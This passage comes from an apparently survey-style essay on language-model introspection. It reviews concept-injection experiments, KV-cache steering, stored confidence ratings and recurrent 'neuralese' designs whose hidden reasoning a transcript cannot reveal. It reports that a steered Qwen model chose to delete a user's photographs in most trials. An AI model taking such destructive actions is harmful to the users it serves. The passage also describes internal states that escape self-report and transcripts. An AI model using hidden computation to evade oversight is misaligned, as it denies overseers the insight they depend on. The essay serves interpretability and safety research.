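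A looped transformer is different, although news reports can make it sound similar. It runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm among safety researchers when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra was built this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that looping repeats computation at a single position and passes no additional state to the next one. Raschka likewise compares it to having more ordinary layers. Looping gives a model more computation for detecting and describing a state before it produces a token, but the results can still reach the first layer at the next position only through that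 token.

| Design | What later positions receive besides the words | Can a top-layer state reach the bottom of the next position without becoming a word? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Keys and values | No |
| Looped transformer | Keys and values | No |
| Coconut | Keys and values, and the top-layer state during wordless steps | Yes, during those steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Keys and values, and the top-layer state | Yes, at every step |
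| Attention Latent Feedback | Keys and values, the top-layer state and outputs from individual layers | Yes, at every step |

Where the answer in the last column is yes, even the narrower claim about tokens fails. The final balance between "car" and "truck" could be available to the whole network at the next position. Computation could also continue from one position to the next, so an 80-layer model might apply 80,000 layers in sequence over 1,000 positions. Redwood Research calculates the depth of Coconut-style reasoning the same way, multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of wordless steps.

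These designs also change what a transcript determines about a model's activations. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* notes that each wordless step in Coconut is a deterministic function of the input before it. Someone with the weights could therefore recompute the steps in order if they knew where they occurred. But if a model answers after ten wordless steps and someone gives the question and answer to a fresh copy as plain text, the copy's cache will lack those steps and may differ at every position after them. The activations would then depend on whether the model had reached the answer itself or received it, which cannot be determined from an ordinary cache.

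Recomputation could fail altogether if the hidden steps were random. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) mentions GRAM, a small reasoning system that treats reasoning as a distribution over possible sequences of hidden states. If a language model drew its hidden states at random and nobody saved the draws, the weights and the transcript would no longer determine what those states had been. The model might still be able to report them from its cache, but no outsider could reconstruct them afterwards.

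Some recent models, called hybrids, have a second store beside the KV cache because some of their layers replace attention with a running state that is updated at each token. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested what each store contributes by carrying over only one of them from the context. In one example, the context was an instruction to answer only in French. With the cache alone, the model could say that the requested language was French, but it greeted the user in English. With the running state alone, it answered "Bonjour!" A hybrid model could therefore retrieve an instruction from its cache and report it correctly while its running state determined whether it obeyed.

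## Experiments that plant a concept and ask the model about it

A transformer keeps activations that later positions can read, but it may be unable to use them in a self-report. To test this, researchers must compare a report with the state it describes, and they rarely know what that state is. Lindsey avoided this problem by creating the state. In concept injection, a researcher adds an activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to the model's computation and asks whether the model notices anything.

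### How to plant a concept

To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. Part of that pattern reflects the request and has nothing to do with bread, so Lindsey subtracted the average pattern for the same request about other words:

*v* = *a*(bread) − average of *a*(other words)

The difference *v* is the concept vector. During the test, the researcher multiplies it by a strength *α* and adds it to the residual stream *h* at one layer:

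new *h* = *h* + *α* *v*

The model usually doesn't detect a concept planted at low strength. At high strength, it may talk only about the concept instead of answering the question, or produce garbled text.

A researcher first tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model replies "Ok", and the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. Nothing in the text before the injection reveals the concept.

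### Why "yes" has to come before the name

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the rule about order, a model could succeed by inferring the injection from its own output. It might write "bread" because of the injection, notice that the word was out of place, and conclude that someone had tampered with it.

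The rule also helps to exclude direct translation, because pushing the model towards "bread" does not in itself push it towards "yes". Morris and Plunkett therefore consider the detection part of this experiment the strongest existing test for ruling out reports that match a state without depending on it.

With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

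Lindsey tested several more mundane explanations. The vectors did not increase the model's "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. The model still detected 18% of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This makes it less likely that the model claimed an injection just to get a chance to talk about the injected concept. Random vectors had much less effect. Even when scaled to the size of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, they led the model to claim a detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

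The results depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey gave no explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

The rule about order is better at ruling out a deviant cause for the "yes" than for the name. Once the model has claimed an injection, it may still produce the name by direct translation, as in the "love" example. Both parts of a successful report are therefore correct, but they may have come about in different ways.

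### "My typical amphitheaters"

In one of the failures, Lindsey injected the concept of amphitheaters at a late layer. The model first denied detecting an injected thought. It then said, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

The final report is accurate and the injection caused it, but the causal route seems to have changed partway through the answer. At first the injection affected only the choice of a word, which is direct translation without a self-description. Once the word was in the text, the model could notice that it made no sense there. From that point the report looks like self-inference, much as when the steered Claude discovered the bridges in its own answers, except that here it happened within a single sentence.

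A transformer's design makes this pattern likely when the vector is injected near the top of the network. The vector then has few layers left to affect a judgment about whether something is wrong, whereas the sampled word "amphitheaters" passes through every layer at the next position.

The transcript does not prove that the model relied on the word. The injection was still active, and an internal signal might have grown strong enough to reverse the denial at about the same time. Researchers could test this by giving an unsteered model the same opening and seeing whether it also broke off, as McKenzie and colleagues did with the Llama model that corrected its own explanation.

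### Detecting without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others and varied the layer and strength of the injection, running 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model claimed an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

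Naming the concept was much harder. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of coherent answers at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected.

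They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fills in a likely word. "Apple" is plausibly a default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, though only 2.4% when asked to pick a random one. Llama rarely gives it more than 2% on such requests, so its tendency to answer "apple" is harder to explain.

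The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, and Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence for their view. But the wrong guesses were unrelated partly because the grading model was told to accept any related word, such as "cold" for "snow", so near misses counted as correct. Even so, correct answers were rare, so there cannot have been many near misses.

Their other experiments affected naming and detection differently. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok" reply to the researcher's introduction with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Blood." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Llama's largest gains were 9.3 and 7.8 points, and naming gained more than detection at every layer in both models. A model that has detected something can evidently take a word for it from the conversation.

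Neither model ever claimed to detect an injection when the odd word appeared without one, so their detections do not seem to come from noticing strange text in an earlier turn. This also gives some reason for caution about the amphitheaters transcript, although an odd word in the middle of a sentence may be more conspicuous than one in an earlier turn.

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been at layer 50 or above. This suggests that in the original experiment the continuing injection often produced the concept's name. At layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where Qwen detected the most injections, stopping early made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept, so information about the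 concept must have persisted after the injection ended. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that a model could partly distinguish nine concepts after an injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them as its own state.

The timing of the guesses fits their account. The first token of Qwen's answer often made clear that it was reporting an injection, but its guess at the concept came later. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. If Qwen had identified the thought as snow from the start, we would expect it to name snow no later than it would have named an apple.

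### A control that turned out to be ambiguous

Lederman and Mahowald have changed their minds about a control in which they injected a concept into Qwen, gave it a transcript of the experiment with another model, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence either way, so a "yes" had to come from some general effect of its own injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which casts doubt on its self-reports at those layers.

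At some early layers, though, Qwen answered "yes" much more often about itself than about another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access, since a model that was only inferring should have treated both cases alike. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, the rate of "yes" fell to about the same low level, so the length of the prompt seems to have produced the gap.

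They then tried a short prompt about a separate model called Chat. The rate of "yes" answers about Chat was well above the rate in the long version, but often still significantly below the rate for Qwen itself. This somewhat supports their original reading, though they are now less confident in it.

Their current case for real detection rests on a wider set of comparisons at the better layers. Injections also led Qwen to say in 29% of answers at one setting that it could feel hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often, at rates of 30 to 60%. Some of those reports may therefore be the same kind of error as the claim about the cow, but probably not all.

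### How "no" becomes "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a network that produce these answers. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model that strongly defaults to answering no. They found that a group of features in its later layers, which they call gates, maintains this default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of other features respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Each contributes only weak evidence, but together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes.

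To test this account, the researchers reset the gates in steered runs to the values they would have had without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the gates' values from steered runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 25.1% of cases. The model's claim therefore depends on the state of the gates, whether or not anyone has planted a concept.

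Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. Macar and colleagues measured this by starting the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model continue. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates unchanged and 46.2% with the gates reset. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers, where a push towards "bread" can affect the next word almost directly.

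These results support Lederman and Mahowald's split between detecting and naming, but they complicate the idea that detection doesn't depend on content. In one set of examples, Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments". Some of the features that supply evidence are also specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Detection therefore depends heavily on the concept, but the gates combine many kinds of evidence into a single answer that doesn't distinguish them. The model then answers "yes" to different concepts, much as McDonnell's pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson triangles alike.

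Zou and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their ten-token task, where a model can also answer that no token received an injection. They identified 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select the position. They then combined the 32 heads from a run with an injection at one token with the later heads from a run with an injection at another. Depending on the model, the answer matched the later heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the other run in only 3 to 5%.

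A model can therefore sometimes report both that something is wrong and where the change is. But Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials, so the success rates in this task are for favourable cases. One of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered "none" in only 63% of trials without an injection, averaged over six versions of the task.

Training strongly affects whether a model reports an injected concept. Macar and colleagues found that the version of Gemma that had not been trained as an assistant reported one about equally often whether or not a concept had been injected. In the OLMo family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell these cases apart appeared only when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and not when it was trained on good answers alone.

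Later training can also hide a model's ability to detect planted concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate for concepts planted at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a small trained component to the network raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. So a model's answer of "no" is weak evidence that it hasn't registered a planted concept.

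### Whether the model detects its own state or just an anomaly

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but doubt that this shows that the models monitor their internal states. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often classified these trials as injections too.

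That two-answer choice was unfair because neither answer mentioned instructions in the prompt, so Singh and colleagues added a third for manipulation through the text. Llama's accuracy was then close to chance, and most of its answers were "injection". Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen 2.5 72B seldom reported any kind of manipulation. None of the three could reliably distinguish a change in its activations from an odd instruction in the prompt.

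This result shows that the models do not know where the anomaly came from, but it does not show that they detect injections by reading text. The text was the same in trials with and without an injection, so the injection must have affected the answer through the activations. A report that depends on the injection in this way can still be grounded and internal. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if the mechanism is a general anomaly detector. Singh and colleagues disagree and think Macar and colleagues' circuit could equally well be an ordinary detector.

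A more sceptical essay, *Introspection or entropy?*, questions whether the answer "yes" indicates detection at all. It examines 14 open models and compares how injections change the model's preference between "yes" and "no". If *z* is the score the model gives each word, the shift is:

Δ = [*z*(yes) − *z*(no)] with the injection − [*z*(yes) − *z*(no)] without it

The essay subtracts the shift on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from the shift on the question about injected thoughts. The difference averaged 0.013 across the models (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but ranged from +4.14 for one small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

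According to the essay, injections mostly make models less certain. They weaken a strong preference for "no", which makes "yes" more likely, and often weaken a strong preference for "yes" as well. Lindsey's control could miss this because it counted answers. Suppose "no" leads by 4 points on the question about injected thoughts and by 12 points on the one about the flat Earth, and an injection halves both leads. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" rises from about 2% to 12% on the first question but stays below 0.3% on the second. The model would then seem to detect injections without being generally inclined to say "yes".

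*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for small models, where a general shift towards "yes" accounted for the whole effect. It says that much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may be different.

There are good reasons to think that the models' detections reflect more than a general shift toward "yes". A loss of certainty can raise the rate of "yes" answers to 50% at most, but Gemma detected some concepts almost every time. Lederman and Mahowald measured their two models' preference for "yes" at each layer. Injections raised it greatly on the question about injected thoughts, even when the model went on to answer no, but tended to lower it on unrelated questions. A general shift also can't explain how models pick the right token out of ten in Zou and colleagues' task.

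In another of the essay's tests, the researcher asked whether the model detected an injected thought about a named concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model was significantly more likely to say yes when the concepts matched. The essay treats this as a failure of introspection, but the result supports Lederman and Mahowald's view equally well, because a model that detects injections without knowing their content would be expected to answer the same way.

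### Tests on newer models and other states

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, and Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most later evidence therefore comes from models with public weights. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both images and text, including two from the Qwen3.5 family. Each model had to say what it saw in an image, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was about. The rates in the table include only answers that used the exact word, so they are lower than rates that also include related words.

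| Study | Model | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% (exact word) | 3 of 972 |
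| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% (exact word) | 0 of 51 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% (exact word) | 0 of 151 |

The split between detecting and naming is most extreme in Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemma is the main exception, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether direct translation could explain its success. When they gave it the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it produced the concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. If the injections had simply pushed Gemma towards a word, they should have worked in both cases.

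The comparison is suggestive, but the two questions differ in more than one way. A model asked for any word is already more likely to produce some words than others, and these compete with the injected concept. A model that has just reported an injected thought has to say what the thought was, and the concept may be the strongest candidate left. The other models showed no such advantage. Qwen3.5-35B named the concept less often when asked about its thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

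Gemma was also poor at telling where a concept came from. When researchers injected a concept at the usual strength and showed a blank image, Gemma reported seeing the concept in 22.7% of trials, and at double the strength it did so in 51%. Lindsey had found that Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly while reporting a thought injected at the same tokens, but showing Gemma a picture of an unrelated object reduced its correct reports of the injected thought from 34.7% to 2.7%. When the researchers reworded the prompt and injected nothing, Gemma still reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures, such as "temptation" for a picture of an apple.

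Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tried a wider range of changes to the computation of eight open models. None of the models could report better than chance whether it had been altered, although their activations contained this information. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence varied. Comparing its stated confidence on an altered run and an unaltered run would have identified the altered one 64.7% of the time.

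In a later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a pattern that other researchers had linked to pain into Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. The models did a neutral task during the injection and were questioned afterward. Qwen 2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. With few exceptions, the smaller models named it no more often than they did after only rereading the text they had written during the injection. Keeping the injection on during the question made little difference at the usual strength.

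Yet a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly from the activations just before the report, and the smaller models learned to report the state after some training. The pattern also affected what the models did. When Qwen 2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under the pain pattern and at most 29% under the sadness pattern. A state can therefore change a model's decisions, and be easy for researchers to detect, without appearing in the model's self-reports.

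### Which part of the report is direct

Suppose a model answers, "Yes, I detect an injected thought about bread, and it feels out of place." The case for calling a part of this answer direct is strongest for the "yes". It can come in the first token, it depends on the activations even when the text is held fixed, and resetting the gates can remove it. But it is direct only as a report that something is unusual, and only in models and at layers where "yes" is more frequent than the model's general tendency to agree with strange suggestions would explain.

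The word "injected" in a model's report is mostly a guess about the cause. That explanation comes from the researcher's message, and the models Singh and colleagues tested could not distinguish an injection from an odd instruction.

A model may say "bread" for several reasons. While the injection is still active, the model may be translating it directly into the word. If the word is already in the conversation, the model may take it from there. If neither source is strong enough, it may say "apple" instead. Some information about the concept does outlast the injection, and Gemma's results leave open the possibility that some models know the content more directly. But a correct name does not show that the model knew the concept when it said yes, since Qwen often reached the right word only dozens of words later.

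Lindsey does not claim that the last part of the answer is accurate. The experiment cannot check whether the thought felt out of place, and the model may have added that detail because the prompt had told it to expect an injected thought.

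## Experiments that keep the model's text from giving the answer away

In ordinary concept injection, the push towards "bread" usually continues while the model answers, so the model may say the word by direct translation or notice it in its own text. Other researchers have tried to make sure a model asked about one of its states cannot find the answer in anything it has written.

### Steering only the cache

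vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post from December 2025, described a way to do this with the KV cache. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, processed a user's message and a ready-made reply that consisted only of a pair of curly brackets. vgel steered the model towards "cat" during this exchange, then switched the steering off and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" The words were the same with and without the steering, which could therefore affect the answer only through the stored keys and values.

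Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the experiment to nine concepts and 24 prompts. They steered layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64, began the model's reply with "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", which reveals shifts too small to notice in sampled answers. An injection hardly changed this probability with a plain question, but raised it to 39.9% when the prompt included the document on how a model might have access to its earlier states.

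The document was part of the first message, so it also gave the researchers more text to steer. In vgel's test with "cat", the probability of "yes" was 53% with the document and 4% with meaningless Latin of the same length. The probability was 22% when the prompt included the document but wrongly said that the injection covered only the curly brackets. Length therefore explains little of the effect in this case.

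The explanation did not have to be true, however. In some prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. They measured accuracy as the average of the rates of "yes" answers with an injection and "no" answers without one, so guessing would score 50%. With the document, accuracy was 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one. The model could evidently detect a change without an accurate description of what the researchers had done.

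The model did equally well when the researchers added the meaningless Latin and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". But a concept still active in the cache may simply be salient, and a model can report that without recognising that anyone has interfered.

### Control questions and a document that backfired

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked 24 questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. When the prompt described the injection truthfully, the injections changed the probability of "yes" on these questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random patterns the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" on the question about injections by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors.

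The model's answers shifted more on questions it was less certain about. The largest shift was 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and 25.8 points on questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The answer to the question about injections shifted by 39.1 points with the document, but under several other prompts it shifted less than answers to the questions that invite mistakes. Some of the effect may therefore come from a loss of certainty, as *Introspection or entropy?* suggested for ordinary injection.

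The document also affected other models differently. The table gives accuracy for the question about an injected thought.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | About 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did well until it read a document stating that models can introspect. It then claimed to detect an injection in 97% of cases without one. Its accuracy was 37.9%, which implies that it said "yes" in only about 73% of cases with an injection, so an injection made "yes" less likely. The document seems to have led Llama to claim introspection in general. For the larger Qwen model, the document worked no better than several others, including one about gardening and a passage of filler. These differences make it hard to conclude that the document teaches models how to use their caches.

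### Which concept was it?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether the cache preserved the content of an injection by giving the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asking for the number of the one they had injected. A lingering push towards the word "death" would not by itself make the model say "5", so direct translation cannot easily explain a correct answer.

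They measured success by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the injected concept *C* reduces uncertainty about the model's guess *G*:

*I* = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G* | *C*)

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and random guessing would give zero. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". The prompt that produced the 39.9% result gave 1.05 bits, compared with 0.61 without the document.

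High success rates for single concepts can be misleading. With the 1.05-bit prompt, the model almost always chose "programming" when that was the correct answer, but "programming" and "truth" together made up three-quarters of all its guesses. Mutual information accounts for this bias towards certain guesses, so the cache must have carried some information about the concept.

These figures come from layer 62, two layers before the end, and not from the model's actual answers. The researchers used the logit lens, which turns the state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it were the last layer's. Using the same method on the yes-or-no question, they found a difference between injected and normal runs from about layer 48. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% at around layers 58 to 62. In the last two or three layers, that probability fell sharply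 and information about which concept had been injected faded.

Training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, or its training text may have made claims of such abilities seem unlikely. Macar and colleagues' gates, which keep another model's answer at "no" by default, could be a related mechanism, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this. vgel also warns that the logit lens can mislead, and found a smaller rise in "yes" at some late layers even without steering. The model's self-report is the answer it gives, not a tendency towards "yes" at layer 60, so if it answers "no", the self-report is false.

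The design rules out self-inference from the words, because they never changed, and the model could not have known from training which runs were steered. The design leaves open what kind of retrieval took place. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that the effects may have persisted without the model recognising them. The steered cache may resemble the cache for a text about death. A model asked which concept someone injected could then choose the one the conversation seems to be about, as it would with any other text. This would explain why the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance on the prompt with the highest mutual information.

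### Confidence stored before anyone asks for it

Kumaran and colleagues studied models' confidence in their answers, a state that models have without any steering. A model might work out a confidence rating only when someone asks for it, by looking back at the question and its answer. Or it might evaluate the answer straight away and retrieve that evaluation later.

In one experiment, researchers took questions that Gemma 3 27B had already answered, such as the name for a hare's nest, and put each question and answer into a new prompt. Instructions below the answer asked the model to rate how likely it was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any written reasoning. A line break, which is a token with its own activations, separated the answer from the instructions. Those activations cannot reflect the request for a rating, because it comes later.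 If they influence the rating, the model must have begun evaluating the answer before it was asked to.

The researchers built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations in 25 cases of very low confidence from those in 25 cases of very high confidence. Adding the vector at the line break raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Steering also worked at the colon just before the model's rating, but mainly in later layers. It had no effect at the token immediately after the line break, so the line break seems to have a special role.

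In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, which made the model's rating fall to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break in a single layer. At layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them one token later recovered none.

Recovery was only partial because later positions could still read the averaged answer and the other layers at the line break were still computing from it. Kumaran and colleagues also accept that the line break may be only one of several places the model gets its rating from.

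The line break might have stored only the answer, with the model evaluating it later. To test this, the researchers swapped the activations at the line break between questions. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the rating in a high-confidence case, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between two cases of similar confidence had much less effect. The line break therefore carries information about confidence that can be moved to a different question.

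### Where the rating gets its information

Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular positions and counted how often the rating changed. They tested both a short prompt, in which the request for a rating followed almost immediately, and the original prompt with its long list of rating classes.

| Prompt | What the researchers blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The final colon from reading the question and answer | About 10%, as in the control |
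| Short | The final colon from reading the line break | Up to about 21% |
| Short | The line break from reading the answer | About 20% |
| Long | Every later token from reading the answer | 70% |
| Long | Every later token except the line break from reading the answer | 40% |

The results for the short prompt suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon. Blocking the first step mattered most at layers 22 to 28 and blocking the second at layers 30 to 36, which is consistent with that order. In the long prompt, preventing the colon from reading the line break made no difference. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lay between them, and some of these had probably picked up the stored evaluation and passed it on.

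Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute its confidence on request. The last row of the table makes me less sure that this holds for the long prompt. In that test, the line break could still attend to the whole answer, yet 40% of the ratings changed, so other tokens must normally attend to the answer too. Many of those tokens are in the instructions, where the request for a rating is already in the context. Blocking only the final colon would not reveal an evaluation computed at those tokens. The experiments show that a useful evaluation exists before the request, but the model may add to it afterwards.

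The pattern also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and on mathematics questions. It was less clear in Magistral Small, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Restoring or swapping the line break's activations still affected the model's rating, but replacing them with an average did not. Information about its confidence was spread across the written reasoning, so the model could presumably get it from there.

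### Whether reading one's answer internally is still self-inference

The evaluation at the line break depends on the answer's tokens, so it might be self-inference that happens early and isn't written down. A reader could also read "a hare's nest is called a form", judge whether it is right, and remember the verdict until asked.

When Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence, the model was processing an answer in its prompt, not writing one. The activations are the same either way, but this means Gemma did not need to have written the answer itself to evaluate it.

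If the evaluation recorded how the model arrived at its answer, it should depend on the state just before the answer, from which the model chose the first word. The researchers steered the model at that position and replaced its activations there, but neither intervention changed the rating. The rating also did not mainly reflect how probable the chosen words had been. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in confidence, while activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The model seems to judge how well the answer fits the question rather than how uncertain it was while answering.

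Researchers can also compare a model's confidence in its own answers with its confidence in other answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that a model gave its own wrong answers only 0.044 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. When its own answer was correct but worded differently from the reference answer, it gave the two about the same confidence. These results suggest that a model judges its own answers much as it judges anyone else's, with a slight preference for answers it would give.

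*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as the assistant's than in one presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60% when they were presented as the assistant's. Models could show this difference without special access to their own answers, because the label that marks the author is part of the text. For these wrong answers, the assistant label made their judgement worse.

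Gemma's rating still differs from an outside reader's in an important way, because the activations at the line break can depend on how Gemma processed the answer's words. Steering at the last token of the answer also changed the rating, although the words stayed the same. An outsider with only the text would have to judge the answer from their own knowledge and might be sure of an answer that Gemma had low confidence in. But Gemma would use its own activations in the same way to judge a stranger's answer, so this difference alone does not make the judgement introspective.

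I think the answer depends on which state the report is about. Suppose someone fills in a crossword answer, looks at it, and thinks it seems wrong. An hour later they say, "I had doubts about that one." They formed the doubt by reading what they had written, but they don't have to read it again to know they had the doubt. Similarly, Gemma infers its evaluation from its answer, but it can report that evaluation directly in its later rating. If Gemma said instead that it had hesitated between two answers, the evaluation would only be evidence about an earlier state, and the report would be self-inference even if every step after the answer took place inside the network.

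Lindsey's internality condition gives the same result, because it concerns the path from a particular state to the report. The path from the evaluation to the rating can stay inside the model, even though the answer being evaluated consists of sampled words.

Direct translation is also an unlikely explanation for the rating. The names of the rating classes appear only after the line break, so the activations there can hardly be promoting the words "Highly likely" already. The model has to convert the evaluation to the scale in the instructions at later positions, and the researchers found a similar pattern when they asked for a number from 0 to 100. The experiment leaves open whether the model represents the evaluation as its own confidence or just as a property of the answer. It was asked to judge how likely the answer was to be correct, which a model can do without thinking about itself.

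### Asking about choices that are not in the context

A model can also have a stable disposition that shows only in its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini such dispositions by training them to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, called Macbeth, was buying a flat, and another, called Thor, was buying a refrigerator. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every agent, the researchers drew five random weights *ω* between −100 and 100, and the agent always preferred the option *o* with the higher score:

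score(*o*) = *ω*₁*o*₁ + *ω*₂*o*₂ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅

Macbeth was therefore as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The models saw 50 of each agent's choices during training but never the weights. The researchers then gave the models new choices and calculated the weights that best explained what they chose. These weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to imagine making a choice for an agent and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without saying what they would choose. They repeated this ten times per agent and averaged the reports. The averages correlated with the actual weights at about 0.5, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. But without the training, the models' reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so ordinary assumptions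 about what people look for in a flat cannot explain the trained models' success.

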